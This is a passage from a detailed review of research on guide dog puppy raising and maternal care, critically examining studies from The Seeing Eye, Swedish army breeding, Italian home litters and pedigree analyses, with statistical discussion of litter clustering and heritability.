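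Harvey and colleagues also found no link between a dog's behavior and whether its raiser had owned pet dogs before. Serpell and Duffy thought that schools could get better results by recruiting experienced dog owners, but the British data suggest that general experience with dogs may not be equivalent to experience with guide dog puppies. If so, a school would do better to keep its existing raisers than to recruit new ones who already own dogs.

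Findings on raising puppies in homes with other dogs are mixed. The British puppies that lived with other dogs had higher energy scores, which guide dog schools don't want. Serpell and Duffy cite an early study in which guide dog puppies from homes with other dogs were less distracted by unfamiliar dogs on walks, and an Australian study in which German Shepherds from such homes did worse on tests of fearfulness and sociability. These studies used different breeds and measures, so they don't directly contradict one another, but they give schools little reason to require or avoid homes with other dogs.

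### Raising practices in Australia and across schools

Lara Batt and her colleagues used graduation as the outcome in three studies with Guide Dogs NSW/ACT, the guide dog school for New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. They therefore did not rely only on raisers' opinions of their dogs.

The only experiment among the three was a trial of extra classes. Batt, Batt and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of structured sessions for juvenile training and socialization*, randomly assigned 60 young Labradors and Golden Retrievers to three groups of 20. Raisers in one group attended training sessions for six weeks and brought their dogs for five of them. The dogs learned to sit, lie down, come when called and walk on a loose leash, with a clicker to mark correct responses. A second group spent five weeks in socialization classes, which covered the same discussion topics without the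 training. The third group had only the school's usual program.

Neither kind of class affected the success rate or the chance that a raiser would take another puppy. Random assignment should have spread timid puppies and novice raisers fairly evenly across the groups, so this is a cleaner comparison than any of the surveys. But the trial was far too small to detect a modest benefit. With 20 dogs per group, it had a good chance of showing a significant effect only if a class raised the success rate from about 50% to about 90%. The controls also had the school's ordinary raising program, so the trial tested the effect of a few extra weeks of classes and did not compare good rearing with poor rearing.

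*The Value of Puppy Raisers' Assessments of Potential Guide Dogs' Behavioral Tendencies* (Batt, Batt and colleagues, 2009) compared raisers' questionnaires with their dogs' results. It considered many possible predictors, including exercise, socialization, time alone, the dog's reactions to people and other dogs, and the raiser's record with earlier puppies. The two most important predictors were the number of dogs in the household and the raiser's own prediction of whether the dog would succeed.

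The second of these makes sense, since someone who has lived with a dog for a year has seen it in more situations than a short test can cover. It also strengthens the concern about memory, because if raisers can tell which dogs are likely to fail, that knowledge may affect all their other answers about the year.

In their third study, *Relationships between puppy management practices and reported measures of success*, Batt, Batt and colleagues (2010) compared whole schools. They approached 76 organizations and received usable answers from 36, in 15 countries. They measured what share of the dogs that began the program graduated as guides, and what share were working a year later. The two measures differed significantly. The researchers preferred the second because it also accounts for dogs that pass the course and then fail on the job.

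*Spotlight on Assistance Dogs* (Bremhorst, Mongillo and colleagues, 2018) summarizes which school practices were associated with a higher share of dogs working after a year. Schools did better if they collected information from raisers through questionnaires, but not if they used interviews. They also did better if they considered staff feedback when making decisions about puppies, used Labrador and Golden Retriever crosses, bought dogs from outside breeders, or set quotas to match the number of graduates to demand.

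If questionnaires help, they presumably do so by helping staff notice a problem early enough to address it. But schools that use them may also be better run in other ways. Thirty-six schools are too few to separate the effects of so many practices, especially when the schools report their own success rates and each sets its own standard for a good enough dog. Bremhorst and colleagues treat the results as leads for further research, which seems right.

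### What helps and hinders raisers

More recent studies focus on the raisers. None of the studies below measured graduation, so they are better evidence about the difficulties of raising a puppy than about how much those difficulties affect the dogs.

For their 2020 study, Mai and colleagues interviewed raisers and staff from 11 organizations. First-time raisers often expected too much of a young puppy and worried about making mistakes. Some did not know which problems were serious enough to report. Others kept quiet because they thought staff or fellow raisers would judge them. Participants valued weekly visits or classes because staff could notice a new fear before it became established. One supervisor described raisers who posted photographs of themselves letting the puppy off its leash in an unfenced area, after signing a promise never to do so.

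Raisers' attachment to their dogs can also work against the school. The same supervisor described raisers wondering, as the return date approached, "is there something I can do to mess this dog up" so that they could keep it. Mai and colleagues expect that very few people would do this deliberately. It seems more plausible that a raiser who dreads losing the dog would put less effort into correcting its faults.

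The interviews led to an online survey of 231 raisers, mostly in the United States, which Mai and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper. Raisers who rated themselves higher on socialization and training also rated their puppies as more trainable and adaptable, and less anxious, excitable and distractible. Raisers rated their agreement with statements such as "I put enough time into my puppy's socialisation." A raiser who is pleased with a puppy may well agree, so the answers could reflect satisfaction as much as what the raiser did.

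In the survey, raisers with access to puppy sitters, who took the dog for a few hours or a weekend, rated their puppies as less excitable. Those with support from an experienced raiser in the same program reported better socialization and training. Mai and colleagues suggest that sitters may help by introducing the puppy to more people, but it is also easier to find a sitter for a calm puppy.

Morwood and colleagues followed 16 first-time raisers at two campuses of an Australian university. Each raiser had weekly classes and at least one volunteer who could take over the puppy for half an hour to a day. The interviews supported the earlier findings on the value of practical help, but they are not fully independent evidence because four of them had already appeared in work by Mai and colleagues.

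This study was about volunteers' experiences. Researchers at Duke University have since studied the dogs more directly, comparing puppies reared on a campus with puppies reared in homes.

Mentors and sitters are easier to test than most features of a home, because a school can decide who gets them. It could offer a mentor to a randomly chosen half of its first-time raisers and compare the two groups' graduation rates. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, it would need about 390 puppies in each group. The total of about 780 is more than even The Seeing Eye has in a year, so several schools would probably have to run the trial together.

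## Attentive mothers and guide dogs that failed, 2016 to 2017

Guide dog puppies have different experiences even before they meet a raiser, because some mothers spend most of the early weeks with their litter and others often leave it. Hardly anyone had studied whether this affected the grown dogs. Emily Bray, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, studied it at The Seeing Eye and found that puppies of more attentive mothers were more likely to fail as guide dogs. Research on rats had suggested the opposite, that attentive mothers would have better offspring.

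Much of the rat research came from Michael Meaney's group at McGill University. Rat mothers differ in how much they lick and groom their pups and how often they arch their backs over the litter to nurse. The pups of mothers that do a lot of both grow up to startle less, explore more, remember places better and have milder stress responses. To test whether pups inherit these differences, researchers moved newborns to another mother, a method called cross-fostering. In the Functional Breeding Podcast interview *Emily Bray, PhD*, Bray says that female pups born to high-licking mothers but reared by low-licking ones became low-licking mothers themselves, so for this behavior at least, the care a rat received mattered more than its genes.

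### Filming the mothers

Between February and August 2014, 23 dams gave birth at The Seeing Eye's breeding station. Bray and colleagues left out one that had a single puppy and another that had spent long periods away from her litter. The remaining 21 were nine German Shepherds, eight Labradors and four Golden Retrievers, with 138 puppies between them. The University of Arizona's press release, *Successful guide dogs have 'tough love' moms, study finds* (2017), gives the number of mothers as 23, which includes the two that were left out. Bray's thesis, *A Longitudinal Study Of Maternal Style, Young Adult Temperament And Cognition* (2018), confirms that she studied 21.

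The researchers set up cameras outside the pens three days a week for the first three weeks. Each day they recorded two ten-minute sessions in the morning and two in the afternoon, always with all the puppies present and no person in the pen. A full schedule gave two hours of footage per litter per week, about 1.2% of the week, with none recorded at night. Four observers then timed seven behaviors.

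| Behavior | What counted | Correlation with overall score | Consistency, weeks 1 to 2 | Consistency, weeks 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Lying against at least one puppy | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Lateral nursing | Nursing while lying on her side or back | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Orienting out | Looking out of the pen while in the pool | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Time in pool | Whole body in the pool where the puppies lived | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
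| Licking | Licking, grooming or sniffing puppies | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Ventral nursing | Nursing while lying on her stomach | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Vertical nursing | Nursing while sitting or standing | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The consistency figures would be 1 if the mothers ranked in exactly the same order from one week to the next, and about 0 if their order one week was unrelated to their order the next.

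The researchers calculated the overall score with principal component analysis, which replaces several related measures with a weighted sum. Each measure is first rescaled to have a variance of 1. The score is then w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₇z₇, where the z's are the seven rescaled measures and the w's are their weights. For a fixed overall size, the weights are those that make the mothers' scores vary as much as possible. The rescaled measures had a total variance of 7, and the score accounted for 3.78 of it, or 54%. It accounted for 81% of the variance in contact (0.90²) but only 29% of the variance in vertical nursing (0.54²).

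All seven behaviors rise with the score, even looking out of the pen. This makes sense because the puppies lived in the pool, and a dam had to be there to do almost any of these things. The most present dam was in the pool for about 90% of the footage and the least present for about 20%. The score therefore largely measures how much time a mother spent with her litter, and is a much weaker measure of how she treated the puppies while she was there.

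Mothers' scores relative to one another changed little from week to week, with correlations of 0.82 between the first and second weeks and 0.89 between the second and third. Labrador mothers scored 0.56 points higher than German Shepherds, on a scale where one point is roughly the typical distance from the average. Each additional puppy lowered a mother's score by 0.32 points, so a mother with ten puppies would score about 2.6 points below an otherwise similar mother with two.

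Some of that gap comes from the way the researchers calculated the score. They divided contact, licking and nursing times by the number of puppies, but counted a dam as nursing if even one puppy was suckling. Suppose two dams each nurse their whole litter for an hour. The one with two puppies gets 30 minutes per puppy and the one with ten gets 6, although every puppy has fed for an hour. A mother of ten may also be too tired to stay as long, but the score can't separate that from the effect of dividing by litter size.

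Mothers that had raised more litters also scored lower, by 0.16 points per litter. Bray has described this as a difference between first-time and experienced mothers, but only three of the 21 were first-time mothers, and all three had nine puppies. That is too few to draw conclusions about inexperience.

Bray and colleagues also checked the score against other signs of a mother's attachment to her litter, with mixed results. Once a week, while the dam was nursing, a familiar person entered the pen and stood, sat and then hid her face, for a minute each. High-scoring dams stayed with their puppies longer in the second week, but not in the first or third. Only 4 of the 17 dams tested left the pool at all in the first week, so there was little difference to find.

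The other check used cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. The researchers sampled the dams' saliva, took half of each litter away for five minutes, and sampled again 20 and 40 minutes after removing the puppies. Cortisol rose by about a third on average, based on the higher of the two later samples. High-scoring dams tended to have more cortisol beforehand and a larger rise in the first week, but both results narrowly missed the usual cutoff for significance (p = 0.06). By the second week, high scores were no longer linked to a larger rise. This is weak evidence that attentive mothers may have been more anxious than others.

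### Which puppies became guides

For *Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success*, Bray and her colleagues followed 98 puppies to adulthood. By the age of two and a half, each dog had become a guide, become a breeder or left the program, according to dvm360's *Helicopter Parenting and Guide Dog Training Success*. The higher a mother's overall score, the more likely the school was to release her puppies from the program.

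The size of this effect is less clear. Chastant gives an odds ratio of 4.62 for release among puppies of highly attentive mothers, but does not state what difference in maternal behavior this refers to. It might compare puppies of high-scoring mothers with those of low-scoring mothers. In that case, if the school released 15% of the low-scoring group, the ratio would imply that it released about 45% of the high-scoring group, or three times the rate.

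The ratio might instead apply to each point on the maternal score. In that case, if an average mother's puppies had a 30% chance of release, the chance would be about 66% for puppies whose mother scored one point above average and 8% for those whose mother scored one point below. That would be a surprisingly large effect for differences in the first three weeks of life. Either way, the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

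Another limitation is that the 98 puppies provide fewer than 98 independent tests of mothering. The observers couldn't tell the puppies apart on video, so they gave each puppy its mother's score. Littermates also tend to turn out alike because they share parents and surroundings.

Bray and colleagues handled this problem in their analysis of the mothers with generalized estimating equations, which treat all observations from one litter as a cluster and adjust the margin of error for the similarity within it. A standard formula shows how much this similarity could matter for the outcome data. If n puppies come from litters of average size m, and the correlation between littermates' outcomes is ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated puppies. With 98 puppies from 21 litters, m is about 4.7. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce the effective number of puppies to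 about 57, and if littermates always had the same outcome, it would fall to 21. Generalized estimating equations also tend to understate uncertainty when there are a few dozen clusters or fewer, unless researchers add a correction.

If the school's usual success rate of about 70% applied, only about 30 of the 98 dogs failed. Two or three litters with several failures each could account for a good share of those. The outcome study also has 40 fewer puppies than the researchers filmed, which would matter if the reasons for leaving the sample were related to how a puppy's mother had behaved.

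In Penn Current's *Helicopter mothers may hinder guide dogs' success*, Bray's colleague James Serpell said that mothers "not so inclined to coddle their pups" produce more successful dogs. That is a fair description of the 21 litters, but the study can't support advice to make mothers less attentive, because the researchers didn't change any mother's behavior and each mother also passed on her genes. Studies of beagles and military German Shepherds had also found apparent benefits from more maternal care.

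### Barking, isolation and a multistep problem

When the dogs returned to the school at about 14 to 17 months old, the researchers gave them 11 tests of temperament and problem-solving. In one, the dog had to complete several steps to reach a treat. In others, it spent time alone in an empty room, watched a person open an umbrella, or met an unfamiliar mechanical cat.

Dogs with more attentive mothers were more active when left alone and barked sooner at the unfamiliar object. *Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs* treats both as signs of stress and anxiety. These dogs also took longer on the multistep problem and kept repeating moves that had already failed. Dogs that barked quickly, or were slow and repetitive on the multistep problem, were more likely to fail as guide dogs.

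This suggests that constant mothering may make a puppy anxious and less flexible, and that those traits later lead the school to release it. But according to Bray's thesis, maternal style and the adult tests each remained linked to the outcome when the analysis controlled for the other, so the traits measured by the tests probably don't fully explain the link between mothering and release. With only one short session per dog, the tests likely missed some of what mothering changed. Attentive mothering and the puppies' failure may also share another cause.

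The multistep problem also probably doesn't measure intelligence alone. Bray points out in the interview that a cautious dog may touch the apparatus, get scared and do badly, even though it could have solved the problem. In her thesis, sorting the tests into "temperament" and "cognition" beforehand fitted the data poorly, and tests from both categories were related. The slow dogs may therefore have been nervous, in which case the barking and the problem-solving results are partly the same finding.

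If the 11 tests were independent and none was really linked to success, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one would pass the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The umbrella result may be one such chance finding. dvm360 reports that a stronger reaction to the umbrella was associated with greater success in Golden Retrievers but not in Labradors, and only two of the 21 filmed litters were pure Golden Retrievers. The barking and multistep results are easier to believe, since a guide dog has to stay quiet in public and find another way when its usual route is closed.

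The researchers compared how well maternal style, the adult tests, and the two together predicted success. Predictions that used the adult tests did best. A school that only wants to identify likely failures would therefore do better to wait and test the dogs, although by then it has paid for more than a year of rearing. Maternal style would be more useful for choosing which dams to breed from again. It could help with that even if it doesn't cause success or failure, provided that a mother treats her later litters the same way. Bray and colleagues noted that rat, monkey and sheep mothers do, but they had not yet found out whether dogs do.

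### Standing, sitting or lying down to nurse

Earlier dog studies had counted nursing as a single behavior. Bray and colleagues separated the three nursing positions partly because posture seems to matter in rats, where only arched-back nursing has consistently been linked to good outcomes. Rat mothers that nurse this way also lick their pups a lot, so it is hard to tell which behavior helps. The two were easier to separate in these dogs because the correlation between vertical nursing and licking was only 0.34.

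Puppies whose mothers did more vertical nursing were more likely to become guides. These puppies had to scramble and reach for the milk because their mother was upright, whereas puppies whose mother lay on her side could feed easily. Puppies whose mothers did more ventral nursing, in which the mother lies on her stomach, were more likely to fail.

The result for vertical nursing doesn't fit the "tough love" in the press release's title, which suggests that successful dogs simply had less mothering. Mothers that often nursed sitting or standing tended to have higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.54 in the table), yet vertical nursing was associated with success and a higher overall score with failure. If both results are right, the amount of care and the way a mother gives it have different effects, and the best mother for a future guide dog might be one that is seldom in the pool but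 nurses sitting or standing when she is.

Published accounts disagree about how hard ventral nursing is for the puppies. In their paper on maternal style, Bray and colleagues write that when a dam is on her stomach, her nipples are "not easily exposed," and they group this position with vertical nursing as more work for the puppies. But in the press release, their co-author Robert Seyfarth says that puppies in this position have "free access to milk." Li (2024), in *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, also treats it as the easy position. dvm360 describes ventral nursing as lying on the side, which is how Bray and colleagues define lateral nursing.

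The disagreement matters because the link between ventral nursing and failure supports the researchers' explanation, that puppies benefit from having to work for milk, only if ventral nursing is easy, and is evidence against it if ventral nursing is hard. Ventral nursing was also the least consistent behavior in the study. A mother's rank in the second week barely predicted her rank in the third (0.03), so it is doubtful that three weeks of short recordings measured a lasting habit.

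Vertical nursing was much more consistent, so it is the more credible of the two results. But it was rare, and Bray acknowledges that short daytime samples probably missed much of it. A mother that happened to stand up during two recordings could look quite different from one that stood just as often between recordings. Random errors like this usually weaken a real link, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one. With only 21 mothers, though, such errors could also have produced a link by chance.

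### Do small challenges build resilience?

Bray and colleagues suggest that puppies benefit from small difficulties they can overcome. A puppy whose mother stands to nurse has to stretch, push past its littermates and hang on. If its mother then leaves, it has to settle without her. This practice might help a dog stay calm and try something different when it meets an obstacle as an adult. A puppy whose mother is always nearby would get less of this practice.

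Research on brief separations gives the idea some support. In their 2021 review of working dogs, Bray and colleagues report that rodents and primates did worse on later tests of cognition if they were separated from their mothers early in life, either for one to three hours repeatedly over several days or once for 24 hours. Shorter separations dampened stress responses and improved cognition. A mother dog that leaves the pool several times a day might give her puppies similar short separations.

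However, in the interview Bray mentions another possible explanation for the rat results. Returning pups to their mother after a short absence may prompt her to lick and groom them more. The pups would then benefit from the extra care, and the separation itself might do nothing for them. That would fit Meaney's findings well but would not support the small-challenge hypothesis.

The Seeing Eye data can't settle this, because the researchers inferred the challenge from the mother's position and did not measure how hard each puppy worked for milk, how stressed it was or how quickly it recovered. All puppies in a litter received the same score, although a strong one may have fed easily while a weak one struggled. Comparing littermates would be a more direct test. If small challenges help, puppies that worked somewhat harder for milk should do better than their siblings, as long as they still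 got enough.

The hypothesis also has to explain why attentive mothering seemed to help rats but harm guide dogs. Bray suggests that puppies do best with a certain amount of care and worse with either more or less. The Seeing Eye's staff give extra food to puppies that aren't gaining weight, so the study included no truly neglected litters. All the mothers may have given enough care, and the most attentive may have given too much. Jessica Hekman, who interviewed Bray for the podcast, adds that breeders may have unintentionally selected for unusually attentive mothers over generations.

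This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. If more care helps in some population, the mothers there must be giving less than the best amount, and if it does harm, they must be giving more. To test the theory, researchers would have to work out the best amount beforehand, or study mothers across the full range of care and see whether the results rise and then fall. Twenty-one mothers that all provided adequate care are not enough for that.

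Other explanations fit the data about as well. Attentive mothers may have been more anxious, as the cortisol results weakly suggest, and their puppies may have picked up that anxiety. Hekman wonders whether cortisol reaches the puppies through the milk, but Bray hadn't tested the milk. Staff may also have spent more time with puppies whose mothers were often away, especially if those puppies needed extra food. If so, early handling by people could explain some of the apparent benefit of a less attentive mother.

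In the press release, Bray said that "we aren't exactly sure of the mechanisms yet" and warned against going too far in the other direction. Li is less cautious and argues that identifying mothers' nursing styles early, or even changing them, would greatly improve the success rate. Getting every dam to nurse standing up would help only if nursing style itself affects the puppies, rather than merely accompanying some other difference between mothers that does.

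Bray planned a larger study at Canine Companions, with 60 dams and four randomly chosen puppies from each litter, to see whether the findings would hold up. Canine Companions' *Science and Research* reports that the team observed 59 dams. The extra litters matter more than the extra puppies. If the correlation between littermates is again 0.2, 240 puppies from 60 litters would provide as much information as 150 unrelated puppies, compared with about 57 in the first study.

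The new study also addressed several of the earlier problems with measurement. Each puppy wore a patterned collar so that observers could tell it from its littermates, and the cameras recorded at night as well. One full day of recording each week was reserved for vertical nursing. Bray expected that the best kind of mothering might differ between guide dogs and service dogs, so a different result wouldn't necessarily mean the original one was wrong.

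In a thesis on the first ten dams, From (2020) found that vertical nursing was again less common than nursing lying down. But From counted nursing on the back as vertical, whereas Bray and colleagues had counted it as lateral in 2017. Unless the final analysis uses the 2017 definition, it won't be a clean test of the 2017 result. The AKC Canine Health Foundation, whose grant for the study ended in October 2021, lists five papers from the project, none about maternal style.

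## Conflicting studies and the problem of shared genes, 2016 to 2026

Puppies of the most attentive mothers at The Seeing Eye grew into more anxious dogs and failed more often as guides. Researchers elsewhere have looked for similar effects in army dogs, laboratory beagles and family pets, with conflicting results. The observational studies also have trouble separating the effects of care from those of genes, because dams normally rear their own puppies.

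### Army dogs, laboratory beagles and family pets

Foyer and colleagues filmed 22 German Shepherd dams that the Swedish Armed Forces used for breeding between 2011 and 2013. The Armed Forces accept only about 30% of the dogs they breed and reject most of the others for their temperament. The dams lived in foster homes, moved to a kennel about three weeks before giving birth, and stayed with their puppies for eight weeks. Cameras recorded every second hour, day and night, on four days during the first three weeks after birth. That gave 48 hours of video per litter, eight times as much as a full schedule at The Seeing Eye.

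The dams differed consistently, with a correlation of at least 0.84 between their scores on any two of the four days. When the puppies were 15 to 18 months old, the army gave them its standard temperament test, in which dogs meet strangers, hear loud noises and see dummies suddenly appear. Litters that had received more care scored higher for physical engagement, social engagement and aggression. Care had no clear link with confidence (p = 0.23), although the researchers had also expected these litters to be more confident, as the rat studies suggested.

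The result for social engagement may have the wrong sign. In the paper's table of weights, friendliness toward people and acceptance of handling both have a weight of −0.86 on this trait, so a high score should mean a less sociable dog. The paper describes high scorers as more sociable and doesn't mention reversing the scale. The results for physical engagement and aggression don't have this problem.

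Giovanna Guardini's group at the University of Pisa studied much younger dogs. *Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs* describes 12 litters that Italian breeders reared at home and compares them with laboratory beagles the group had studied a year earlier. For the home-reared litters, the researchers filmed each dam for 15 minutes every morning for three weeks, starting when she came back from her first trip outside. Each puppy wore a colored ribbon, so the researchers could measure how much care it received.

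At two months old, each puppy spent five minutes in an arena with four toys and an unfamiliar woman who ignored it. Later that day it spent three minutes alone in an enclosure. Beagle puppies that had received more care explored more when alone and showed fewer signs of anxiety. But home-reared puppies that had received more care howled more and rested less when alone. In the arena they whined more, stayed closer to the fence and played less, though they also paid more attention to the woman.

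Tiira and Lohi surveyed dog owners in 2015 and found more fearfulness in dogs whose mothers had given poorer care. Chastant notes that the survey relied on owners' perceptions of that care. It is the weakest evidence of the four, because most people get a puppy at around eight weeks old and have seen little or nothing of its life before then. Owners of nervous dogs may also be more likely to remember the mother as uninterested.

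| Dogs | Measure of care | Age at test | Dogs that had received more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish army German Shepherds, 22 litters | 48 hours of video per litter | 15 to 18 months | Were more physically engaged and more aggressive |
| Laboratory beagles | Morning observations | 8 weeks | Explored more and seemed less anxious when alone |
| Puppies of several breeds in Italian homes, 12 litters | 15 minutes of video every morning for three weeks | 2 months | Seemed more distressed, and more interested in a stranger |
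| Pet dogs | Owners' opinions | Adulthood | Were less fearful |

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Chastant points out that military dogs need drive and some aggression, while guide dogs need to be calm and adaptable. If extra mothering makes dogs more reactive, it could help a military program and harm a guide dog program, so the Swedish and American results could both be right.

However, the two sets of results don't match very well. The guide dogs with attentive mothers seemed anxious, whereas the Swedish dogs with attentive mothers were neither more nor less confident than the others. Foyer and colleagues also did not report whether the army accepted more of the dogs with attentive mothers, so their study links care to traits that an army wants, but not to success as an army dog.

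Differences in jobs can't explain why the beagles differed from the home-reared puppies, because both groups took nearly the same tests at the same age. Guardini's group suggests that the puppies' surroundings changed the effect of mothering. The home-reared puppies were used to people, while the beagles had met few, so the home-reared puppies may have turned to the stranger for comfort. They may also have found an arena with four toys dull after living in a house.

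That is plausible for the arena, but the two groups also differed in the isolation test, where there was no person to turn to. The researchers had predicted that the isolation results would be the same, so they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data. The groups differed in other ways too. The 12 home-reared litters came from eight breeds and one mix. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to rear puppies of one breed in both kinds of surroundings.

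It is also unclear whether the home-reared puppies were more anxious. Guardini's group treats yawning as a sign of stress, and puppies that had received more care yawned more in the arena but less when alone. The group thinks whining and howling may reflect a stronger bond with the mother, much as a young child with a close bond protests when a parent leaves. A puppy that howls for its mother at two months won't necessarily become a nervous adult.

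The maternal care scores in these studies also measured different things. Licking is central to the rat research, and in the Swedish study it correlated at 0.90 with the overall care score. In the study of home-reared puppies, the published weights imply correlations with the overall score of about −0.07 for licking the puppy's body and 0.67 for licking its anogenital area. None of these studies reported nursing positions separately, although position seemed to matter at The Seeing Eye.

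In Sweden, the score also depended heavily on litter size. As at The Seeing Eye, dividing contact time by litter size favored dams with few puppies. The 11 highest-scoring dams spent only about a third more time in the puppy box than the other 11, but had 2.6 times as much contact time per puppy. Dams with five puppies or fewer scored 1.1 points higher overall than dams with larger litters, on the same kind of scale as The Seeing Eye's.

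Foyer and colleagues tested litter size as a separate explanation for temperament, and it remained in their model only for social engagement. But 22 litters provide little information about which of two closely related measures matters.

Bray's suggestion that puppies do best with a moderate amount of care could also explain the conflict, if the laboratory beagles received less than that and the guide dogs received more. Researchers can't test this with the published scores because each study set its own average to zero, so a mother that counted as attentive among the beagles might have counted as distant among the family dogs. They would first need to put all the mothers on one scale, such as hours of contact per day.

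Small samples probably explain some of the conflict too. If the true correlation between care and some trait were 0.2, a study of 22 litters would find a statistically significant link only about 14% of the time, and its estimate would then have to be at least 0.42, more than double the true value. With 12 litters, the estimate would have to be at least 0.58. Significant results from studies this small therefore tend to be exaggerated, and a later study that finds no significant link doesn't necessarily contradict them.

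Chance alone would rarely make a real effect look significant in the opposite direction. With a true correlation of 0.2 and 12 litters, about one significant result in 18 would have the wrong sign. More likely, chance exaggerated several small effects, and differences in dogs, tests and measures explain why the studies found effects in opposite directions.

### Counting litters instead of puppies

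These calculations use the number of litters because littermates tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between littermates (ρ) is 0.3, the formula in the previous section implies that the 98 puppies from 21 litters at The Seeing Eye provide about as much information as 47 unrelated puppies.

Adding more puppies from the same litters would not help much. As litters get larger, the formula's result approaches the number of litters divided by ρ, so 21 litters could never provide more information than 70 unrelated puppies.

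A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but it is reasonable for young puppies. In *Breed, sex, and litter effects in 2-month old puppies’ behaviour*, Barnard, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017) tested 377 puppies from 74 litters and 12 breeds. Each puppy spent five minutes in a pen with a stranger and unfamiliar objects such as a mirror and a child-sized doll. Litter explained 18 to 27% of the variation, depending on the trait. This includes differences between breeds, which explained 6 to 12%, so the correlation within a single breed may be nearer 0.2. It may be lower still in adult dogs, which have spent a year in separate homes.

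Clustering is a serious problem for the study of home-reared puppies. Its analysis treated 72 puppies as separate cases and reported a p-value of about eight in a billion for the arena test. If ρ is 0.3 and care varied mainly between litters, those puppies provided about as much information as 29 unrelated ones. Only two of the breeds had more than one litter, so mothers who differed in attentiveness often also differed in breed. The link may be real, but the p-value greatly overstates the evidence for it.

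Foyer and colleagues avoided this by averaging the scores in each litter and treating the litter as one case. That is the right approach when every puppy in a litter has the same care score, but it leaves only 22 cases. Their model also included season of birth, and only three litters were born between July and September. Those three had by far the highest average scores for aggression and physical engagement, so the estimates may depend a good deal on a few litters.

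### Separating genes from care

Geneticists divide the variation in a trait into parts. For a puppy's behavior, a simple version is

V_P = V_A + V_M + V_L + V_E

V_P and V_A are the total and additive genetic variance, as before. V_M is the variance from maternal effects, which include the womb and milk as well as licking and nursing. V_L comes from anything else a litter shares, such as its season of birth or the staff on duty. V_E is the remainder, including the puppy raiser's home, chance and scoring errors.

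Full siblings share half of the additive genetic variance (V_A) on average. Littermates also share the effects of their mother (V_M) and litter (V_L), so their shared variance is ½V_A + V_M + V_L. If the total variance is 1 and the correlation between littermates is 0.3, many combinations of V_A, V_M and V_L fit equally well.

| Explanation | V_A | V_M | V_L | Correlation between littermates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
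| Only genes matter | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Only the mother's influence matters | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All three matter | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If only genes matter, a school should choose different parents, but if only the mother's influence matters, it could keep the same parents and change how the puppies spend their first weeks.

Filming the mothers doesn't separate the effects of care from those of genes. If anxious mothers stay close to their puppies and also pass on genes for anxiety, attentive mothers would tend to have anxious offspring even if their attention had no effect. The simple equation applies only when genes and care vary independently. A fuller version adds a term for how strongly they vary together.

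Foyer and colleagues acknowledge that genes could explain their results. Dams genetically inclined to give a lot of care might also tend to have small litters and puppies with a certain temperament. They nevertheless write that the results "clearly show" an effect of maternal care on behavior, which is more than the study can support.

The dam's genes can explain only part of this, though, since half of a puppy's genes come from its sire. Riser and colleagues cite earlier heritability estimates of 0.13 to 0.37 for behavior in German Shepherds. Even if the true figure were 0.37 and a dam's attentiveness perfectly reflected her genes for aggression, the correlation between her care and her litter's average aggression would be below 0.5, assuming dams and sires are matched at random.

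The test statistic in the Swedish study implies a correlation of about 0.7 for aggression, after allowing for season. The dams' genes alone could not easily produce a correlation that high. But with so few litters, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.9, so a purely genetic explanation remains possible. Genes alone could also produce a higher correlation in a study that mixes breeds, because the dam and the sire then both pass on their breed's typical traits.

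### Estimates from pedigrees

With enough records, researchers can estimate the average size of a maternal effect without moving any puppies. Two dogs with the same sire but different dams share a quarter of V_A. Two dogs with the same dam but different sires, born in different litters, share a quarter of V_A plus V_M, so any extra resemblance between them is an estimate of V_M. In practice, researchers make all such comparisons at once by fitting a model to the whole pedigree.

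Schelling did this for the birth weight of puppies. In the simpler of two models, the puppy's own genes explained 21% of the variance. The dam's genes, acting through the conditions she provided, explained 22%, other lasting differences between dams explained 7%, and the litter explained 14%. The mother's influence therefore explained more of the variance than the genes she and the sire passed on. That makes sense for birth weight, which depends on the womb, but variance in behavior a year later may not divide up the same way.

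Guide dog researchers have partly separated the effects of genes and litter on puppies' behavior. Evans, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Crossbreed genetic analysis of a standardised behavioural test*, analyzed 2,127 British guide dog puppies from 298 litters. When the puppies were about six weeks old, before they went to volunteers' homes, assessors scored how they followed a person, accepted restraint, reacted to a toy squirrel and went through a tunnel, among other things. Heritability ranged from 0.01 for the reaction to a noise to 0.24 for following a person and for one of the two scores for being stroked. Being from the same litter explained a further 7 to 14% of the variation in every score except the reaction to a noise.

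The model had no separate term for the mother, and adding one would not have helped much. The puppies came from 229 dams, which averaged 1.3 litters each, so most dams had only one litter in the data. For those dams, a model cannot separate the effect of mothering from the effect of the particular litter.

The litter figure is still useful as a rough upper limit. If it includes all of the mothers' influence, that influence explained at most about a seventh of the variation in any of these scores. The true share could be lower, because most British dams give birth in volunteers' homes and the litter figure also includes differences between those homes. It could be somewhat higher if the model counted some of the mothers' influence as heritability. For the stroking score with the higher heritability, adding half the heritability of 0.24 to the litter figure of 0.14 gives a correlation between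 littermates of 0.26, close to the 0.3 assumed earlier.

The American and Australian records that Riser and colleagues used might be more useful. They cover 3,487 litters from 2,042 dams, or 1.7 litters per dam, and some sires had more than a hundred offspring with scores. Adding terms for the dam and the litter to the analysis would show how much of the published heritability remains. It would not identify which part of mothering matters, because one figure would still combine the effects of the womb, the milk and the licking.

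### Heritability at different ages

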